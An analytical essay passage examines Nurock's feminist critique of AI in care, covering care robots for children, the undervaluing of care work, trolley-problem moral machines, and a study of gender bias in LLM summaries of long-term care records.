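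The evidence fits a weaker claim than Nurock's: children respond to machines as if the machines had feelings, often while knowing that they are machines. It does not show that a child confuses a robot's reminder with her parents' concern. Showing that would require a study of how children with a device like Meyko understand both. Nurock's later account, as Brons summarizes it, fits the evidence better. It holds that people who act "as if" know at some level that they are pretending, though they sometimes forget, whereas the machine does not pretend at all. On this view, the risk is less that a child holds a false belief than that she gives her affection to something that cannot return it.

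Younger children may be more at risk. In *The Minds That Matter*, children were more eager to befriend robots that seemed able to think or feel than one with no mental capacities, and the wish to befriend robots declined with age. Meyko is for children as young as three. Illness might also add to the risk. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which lonely people attributed more human qualities to machines, and Cañamero and Lewis note that diabetes can set children apart from their friends just when they most need support. The experiments were not about sick children, but they give a reason to study sick children separately.

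*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) measured children's brain responses to making up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. It suggests that a child alone with the chatbot may have to do extra work to interpret it socially, while a parent can clear up odd replies and explain what the AI can and cannot do. This supports Nurock's distinction between a device that assists parents and one that replaces them. Éloïse has to ask her parents for the inhaler, so at least in her case Meyko involves them in the routine.

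### Connexion and relation

The 2025 book places these robots in a larger argument about how technology affects human ties. Brons reports that Nurock distinguishes a connexion, a technical link that people can count and standardise, from a relation, a reciprocal bond that rests on empathy, recognition and responsibility for each other. Data points in a network have connexions, whereas two friends have a relation. Meyko links a child, an inhaler, an app and a doctor. All these links are connexions, though they may help the relation between the child and her parents if they end arguments about medicine.

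Nurock fears that connexions are replacing relations, and she links this to patriarchy. She draws on Gilligan, Naomi Snider and Niobe Way for the idea that patriarchy thrives when people lose close relations and with them their empathy. Her fear that caring machines may stunt children's empathy is therefore also political. A society with less empathy would tolerate more domination, and would then be more willing to accept machines in place of people.

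The evidence for this cycle is uneven. Way's interviews with adolescent boys support a link between ideals of masculinity and lost relations, but they do not show that technology caused the loss. Testing whether caring machines weaken empathy would require following children for several years and comparing those who grow up with such machines to those who do not. Robin might even have the opposite effect, because its design gives children practice in noticing when someone else is unwell. Half an hour with a robot is too short to show whether that practice carries over to people.

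Brons also reports that Nurock objects to paternalism in care robots. She thinks the engineers who build them "nudge" people towards healthier behaviour without asking for their consent, so that help can turn into control. This objection is stronger when the user is an adult. Someone has to make sure that a four-year-old takes her asthma medicine, whether or not she consents, but an elderly person who decides to skip a pill has a much better claim to be left alone.

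### The low value of care work

Nurock's distinction also bears on the people who do care work, though she does not spell out the whole argument. She describes masculinisation, in which a job comes to look like men's work as its status rises. We can infer that work people see as feminine, such as care, tends to rank low. She also claims that machines can take over only some of the tasks of care. We might also infer that automation covers the tasks an institution can list and count, such as doses and reminders, while the concern that came with them goes unnoticed because nobody had recorded it.

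Feminist economists have a fuller explanation of the low rank. Dillard-Wright and Smith, in *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing*, use the term "social reproduction" for the work that keeps people alive and able to work, much of it unpaid and done by women. The rest of the economy depends on this work, but standard economic accounts tend to leave it out. Dillard-Wright and Smith see the same neglect in professional nursing, which health systems treat as a cost. Hester cites an estimate that unpaid work in the home, including cooking and cleaning as well as looking after people, takes up more than 45% of all labour time in wealthy countries.

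There is also evidence that nurses drop the relational part of care first when they are short of time. Hester cites a 2013 survey in which 86% of registered nurses had left at least one care activity undone on their last shift for lack of time, most often comforting or talking with patients and educating them. Time pressure, not robots, displaced these conversations, and talking was easier to drop than tasks with a more visible result.

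But Hester mainly argues against the idea that automation takes the countable tasks and leaves the rest. She observes that companion robots do very little housework. Jibo, a "family robot" that reached homes in 2017, could not do many of the things its advertisement had promised, but some owners grieved when the company announced it would shut down the robot's servers. Such robots offer company and play, which are among the parts of care people would most like to have time for. In Hester's words, "we've inadvertently automated quality time", while someone still has to wash the clothes and clean the high chair.

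Meyko does some of both. It takes over a countable task, giving reminders, and imitates the concern a parent might show while giving them. This worsens the undervaluing of care in a way that the simple version of the argument leaves out. If a smiling device can pass for a concerned parent or nurse, people can more easily believe that the concern was never worth much, or that it took them no effort to give.

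Automation could also raise the value of the relational part of care work, if machines did the heavy lifting and left carers more time to talk. Hester's preferred example is Buurtzorg, a Dutch system in which small teams of nurses organise their own work in a neighbourhood. They use software for records and mobile devices to stay in touch, and they have time to dress a wound and then stay for a cup of tea. Nurock's view allows for this, since she welcomes AI that takes over easily automated operations. But whether carers get the saved time can depend on why their employer bought the software. Dillard-Wright and Smith give the example of AI systems that assign nurses to shifts. A hospital may buy one to cope with a shortage of nurses or to spend less on them, and only in the first case are the nurses likely to get the time back.

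## Why Nurock thinks correcting bias is not enough

The usual remedies for gender bias in AI are better data and more diverse teams. Nurock supports both, but she thinks they treat the problem as conjunctural, meaning that it comes from particular circumstances, such as a dataset with too few women's voices. Developers can correct this kind of bias once they find it. A structural bias lies in the assumptions behind a system, such as which problem it should solve, what counts as a correct answer and who counts as an ordinary user.

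Nurock argues that programmers fit data into a structure they have already chosen, and that this structure reflects a view of the world. If that view is patriarchal and nobody questions it, who collects the data matters little, because the data will end up serving the same structure. She concludes that people need to rethink and rebuild the "infrastructure" of AI.

*Mixité et intelligence artificielle* (2019), by the French human rights organisation LDH, gives examples of such assumptions. Engineers have used crash-test dummies built like a standard man weighing seventy kilos. The best bus routes for a city change when planners separate travel data by sex. Like Nurock, LDH concludes that bringing women into science is not enough, and that designers must also take sex and gender into account in the technology itself. But the bus example blurs her distinction. Better data exposed the planners'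 assumption, so data can reveal a structural bias if someone thinks to ask the right question.

### Recruiting women into AI

Women make up only 17% of students in mathematics, engineering and computing, according to a parliamentary record from France's Assemblée nationale. Nurock warns that campaigns to raise such figures can be a form of masculinisation if they rank the "hard" sciences above the humanities. Campaigns that do this change who does the prestigious work but confirm the ranking that made it prestigious.

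This criticism of the message is fair, but it does not apply to the girls who respond to it. A girl who likes mathematics does not become more masculine by studying it, and a school can encourage her without suggesting that philosophy is worth less. There is also a tension in Nurock's position, because her use of the "coded gaze" implies that it matters who writes the code, while her structural argument implies that it matters little who collects the data. She can reconcile the two if women in AI make a difference only when they have the power to change what a system is for.

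*Intelligences artificielles et transformations du travail* (Delias, Nada and colleagues, 2026) describes research that supports this reading. Julie Marques studied an equality programme at the French telecoms company Orange. The women managers who benefited came to share its aims, while the company kept treating other workers differently, although their work was also indispensable. Camille Girard-Chanudet observed the AI team at France's highest court of appeal, where the annotators who prepared judgments for an algorithm were all women. They used legal knowledge to anonymise the documents, and she compares this work to care because it was discreet and essential. Including these annotators in a count of women in AI would raise the number without changing who made the decisions.

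Delias and colleagues also object that many recruitment campaigns urge women to overcome their own "self-censorship", as if a lack of confidence kept them away. They argue in the editorial that women leave computing mainly because sexist violence and discrimination make working conditions hard to bear. This objection is more practical than Nurock's, and employers could act on it without first settling how much the humanities are worth.

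### Moral machines

Nurock's main example of a structural problem is the moral machine, a machine programmed to make moral choices, such as a driverless car or a drone. Since the early 2000s, cognitive scientists have used "trolley" dilemmas to model moral judgment. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Nurock thinks such cases cannot determine what a machine should do, because the two options in a dilemma are by definition equally good or equally bad. A programmer must still pick one. The code then contains one contestable moral outlook, which passengers and regulators may mistake for a neutral calculation. More data would not help, because the dilemma has no right answer. She also objects that the dilemmas bear little resemblance to what drivers face on the road, though she thinks they come closer to the situation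 with a drone.

The trolley case is an awkward example for Nurock. When the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, she imagined the driver of a runaway tram who could only steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. She thought it obvious that he should steer towards the one. She wanted to explain why, with the same numbers at stake, a judge may not have an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Her answer was that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will harm someone whatever he does, so he should harm as few as possible, whereas the judge would harm one man to help others. Many philosophers agree with Foot about the tram, so for them it is not a dilemma in Nurock's sense.

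Nurock can drop the claim that there is never a right answer and keep most of her argument. She only needs to claim that reasonable people disagree about many of the choices a programmer would have to make, such as whether a car should put its passengers before pedestrians.

The Moral Machine, an online survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how such choices could become code. Participants around the world chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare, and by 2018 they had made about 40 million decisions. They tended to favour sparing larger groups and the young, though how strongly varied between countries. Studying these preferences is legitimate and does not assume that the majority is right. In a related project, however, researchers used the answers of 1.3 million participants to build a system that would choose for the car by a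 kind of simulated vote. Nurock's criticism applies to this further step, which turns a record of preferences into a rule for action.

She also draws on Gilligan's reading of Amy, the girl who looked for a third option. *In A Different Code* (Cohn, 2020) turns this into a design principle: an ethics of care would start from the premise that the car must never get into such a situation. Its makers would limit its speed and spend far more on safety than at first seemed necessary. This is good advice, and it moves the moral question from the last second before a crash to decisions made years earlier, but it cannot remove the question. A child can still run in front of a slow, well-maintained car, and even a simple rule to brake and stay in lane determines who bears the risk.

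### From naturalisation to artificialisation

Nurock moves from moral machines to a broader danger, which she calls the artificialisation of ethics. She adapts the idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "naturalisation" to describe how relations of domination, especially between men and women, become habits of thought. People come to see such a relation as natural, meaning both normal and biological. They treat it as part of what men and women essentially are and forget that it has a history.

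Artificialisation is a further problem. AI first acts as a mirror, because its makers build their society's habits into it. People believe that machines are impartial, so they treat the reflection as a standard and follow it. They then change themselves to fit it, as women would have done if they had trained their voices for the cars that did not recognise their speech. Nurock stresses that AI is not solely at fault, since people give it this authority.

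Nurock does not think machine learning removes this danger, though she mentions that a system that learns from examples can learn again from new ones, unlike a fixed rule. She is right that the ability to retrain a system does not ensure that anyone will do so, especially if its users see nothing wrong with it.

The weakest step is the belief in impartiality. Nurock herself writes that research and scandals about bias have changed the public's view of AI quite radically. People who expect a machine to be biased are less likely to take its output as a moral standard. But they may still have to live with that output if a court or a hospital acts on it and gives them no practical way to challenge it. Artificialisation may therefore depend more on how institutions use AI than on whether the public believes it is impartial.

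Nurock uses a similar term, the "artificialist fallacy", for a different mistake. It is the title of the last chapter of her 2024 book, and Brons, reviewing her 2025 book for Ethics of Care, describes it as the belief that what is technologically possible is therefore good or inevitable. The computer scientist Robin Hill (2024) uses a nearly identical phrase, the "artificialistic fallacy", in *Philosophy of Computing*. Hill links it to the naturalistic fallacy, in which people derive what ought to be from what is, and to the faith that every problem has a technical fix. Hill criticizes the habit of justifying a technology's influence by pointing out that the technology exists.

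Suppose a council buys software that ranks requests for home care. If staff accept an unfair ranking because a computer produced it, they artificialise whatever view of need is built into the software. If the council defends the purchase by saying that such software is now possible and bound to come, it commits Nurock's fallacy. If it argues that the software must be acceptable because it is already everywhere, it commits Hill's. Removing bias from the ranking would not answer either of the council's arguments, because both concern whether it should use such software at all.

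### A test on care records

Some councils in Britain already use large language models to summarise the notes that social workers keep about older people. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such summaries depend on gender. The standard was counterfactual fairness, which requires a system to treat a person as it would have done if only the person's gender had been different. In simplified form, for the same record x and any possible output y:

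P(output = y | x, woman) = P(output = y | x, man)

Rickman took real descriptions of care needs from a London council, 361 of women and 256 of men, and used Meta's model Llama 3 to produce a version of each with the gender swapped. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and the clinical facts stayed the same. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

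The table shows how often Gemma and Llama 3 used words from three themes.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

All three of Gemma's differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. For men, Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms. These gaps are modest, but the wording differed more. Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history", and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more often for women, as in a summary of an 84-year-old who was independent "despite her limitations". When the same record was summarised with the patient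 as a man, he had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. In another case, the man's summary named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary called "health complications".

Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men and found only 18 invented medical terms across all the summaries. The main fault was therefore that Gemma left things out for women. Its summaries of women were also more positive. Saying that a woman copes well can harm her, because councils allocate care according to need. But Rickman did not measure decisions about care, and a social worker who visits Mrs Smith may see what the summary missed.

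These models are now old. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI tools downplay women's health issues, study finds*, Google pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already out. Little is also publicly known about which models councils use, so nobody can say how many people such a bias has affected.

### What a fair model means for the structural claim

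Llama 3 is evidence against the strong version of Nurock's claim, that any system built in a patriarchal society will treat women worse whatever its makers do about the data. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, infers from the contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma that the bias came from one model's training choices and was avoidable. Correcting data can also achieve a good deal. Cho describes a small study of software that assessed mental health from mobile phone data. The software was right for 87% of men and 71% of women. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the gap fell from 15.85 percentage points to 1.66, while overall accuracy dropped by less than 1.5 points.

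Llama 3's good result on one task does not show that it is unbiased on others. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in it when it summarised material from Wikipedia. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of invented patient records, found that for 18 of 20 diseases, the proportions of men and women among the patients its predecessor, Llama 2, made up differed from the real ones. A 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that 15 of 16 studies had detected gender bias, though the studies covered many models and tasks, and the count does not show how serious each bias was.

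Nurock has a better reply than pointing to other biased models. Rickman's test measures whether a model treats Mr and Mrs Smith alike. It does not assess the record, the purpose of the summary or the rules for allocating care. Llama 3 could pass even if the council overlooked the unpaid work of a daughter who looks after her mother. Rickman also had to leave out records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation described. In such cases a good summary may need to treat gender as relevant, and treating men and women alike is the wrong standard.

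Cho gives an example that fits this reply. Mental health software may treat a phone owner's shrinking range of movement as a sign of social withdrawal and possible depression. But a woman may stay close to home because she is moving between her house, her children's school and the shops. The designers misinterpret her movement because they overlook care work. Cho proposes recording people's caring roles, which again means better data, but only after someone has questioned the designers' assumption.

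With this reply, however, no evidence could count against the claim, because unequal outputs would prove a structural bias and equal outputs would prove that the bias lies deeper. To avoid this, Nurock would have to name the assumption in each case and say what harm it will cause even when the outputs are equal. For the council, she could predict that a fair summariser will still leave daughters' work unrecorded and their need for respite unmet, which researchers could check.

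### What a developer would do differently

Nurock proposes two remedies, which Brons sets out in his review for Ethics of Care. With "ethics by design", people would reflect on moral questions at every stage of a technology's development, asking whether it encourages relations or mere connexions, and how it takes vulnerability, ordinary life and democracy into account. She contrasts this with "anticipatory design", which assumes that the future is fixed and so helps to bring that future about.

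*Ethics by design for artificial intelligence* (Brey and Dainow, 2023) uses the same name for a method of systematically including ethical considerations in AI development. The European Commission has adopted this method in its ethics review of AI projects. Nurock's version is less procedural and gives more weight to how a technology affects human relations.

If a council asked a developer for a tool to summarise care records, she could correct bias by running Rickman's test, whose code is public, and choosing a model that passes. If she also followed Nurock, she would first ask what the social workers need, which may be fewer cases rather than a summary. She would ask older people and their relatives which details get lost, let them read and correct what the software writes, and test it on the difficult records that Rickman had to exclude. After the launch, she would check whether the time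 saved went into visits.

Many good designers would do some of this without reading Nurock, and her questions do not settle every case. An older man may prefer a reminder on his phone to a daily call from a nurse. The phone offers only a connexion, but insisting on the call would be the kind of paternalism she criticises in care robots. Miramontes Forattini and Connolly, in *Bridging Ethics and Institutions*, discuss a related risk in design projects guided by care. Researchers could unintentionally cause harm if they overrode people's first refusals because they expected the project to benefit those people.

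Nurock's second remedy is "relational responsibility". Brons reports that she worries about harms for which everyone can blame someone else, so that no one seems responsible. If a summary left out Mrs Smith's fall, the council could blame the model, its maker could blame the council for choosing it, and the social worker could blame the summary. Nurock borrows from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who separated responsibility from guilt. In this sense, each of them is responsible for what they will do to prevent the harm in future. This is useful for dividing up tasks in advance, but it cannot replace liability. A company that has promised to test its model has more reason to do so if it will have to pay for failing to. Rickman suggests that regulators who want fairness should require bias to be measured in models used in long-term care.

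A developer may also lack the authority to do what Nurock asks. Miramontes Forattini and Connolly reviewed 308 papers on ethics in technology design and found that 13% used care ethics and 46.6% used utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall consequences. They argue that companies often reduce care to a superficial addition, and that ethical design will not last unless institutions change too. Workplaces that reward people who are always available, for example, penalise anyone with a child or a sick parent to look after. Working hours and promotion rules are more definite targets for Nurock's structural claim than "patriarchal structures", because an employer can change them.

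### Feminist AI or refusal

Feminists who accept that the problem is structural still disagree about whether to build AI at all. Delias and colleagues describe two positions. One goes back to Alison Adam, who in the 1990s called on feminists to go beyond criticism and build their own AI systems. Projects in this tradition remain small, and include artworks, prototypes and workshops where people design datasets together. They aim mainly to show that another kind of technology is possible. The other position is that AI came out of a masculinist and capitalist project and is incompatible with feminism, so feminists should refuse it outright.

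Nurock is closer to the first group. The university's summary of her book (Nurock, 2024) recommends "neither blind adoration nor panic fear", and she wants people to decide together under what conditions new technologies can be ethical. Delias and colleagues focus more on the material side of AI, including the metals, water and electricity it consumes and the badly paid workers who label its data. Brons reports that Nurock mentions such workers too, but her 2020 article is mostly about the ideas built into AI. A fair summariser that recorded the daughter's work could satisfy Nurock on many of her questions and still depend on labour that Delias and colleagues regard as exploitation.

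Refusing to use AI tools is also difficult, as the editors of the 2026 issue found. Short of time, they used a generative AI tool to start translating an interview for the issue, noticed the contradiction, and had to rewrite much of the result. They argue that such tools spread by exploiting a lack of time and resources, often in professions where most workers are women. Social workers are under the same pressure, and if they refused the software, they would still have to read records that can go back decades and may contain a detail that someone's safety depends on.
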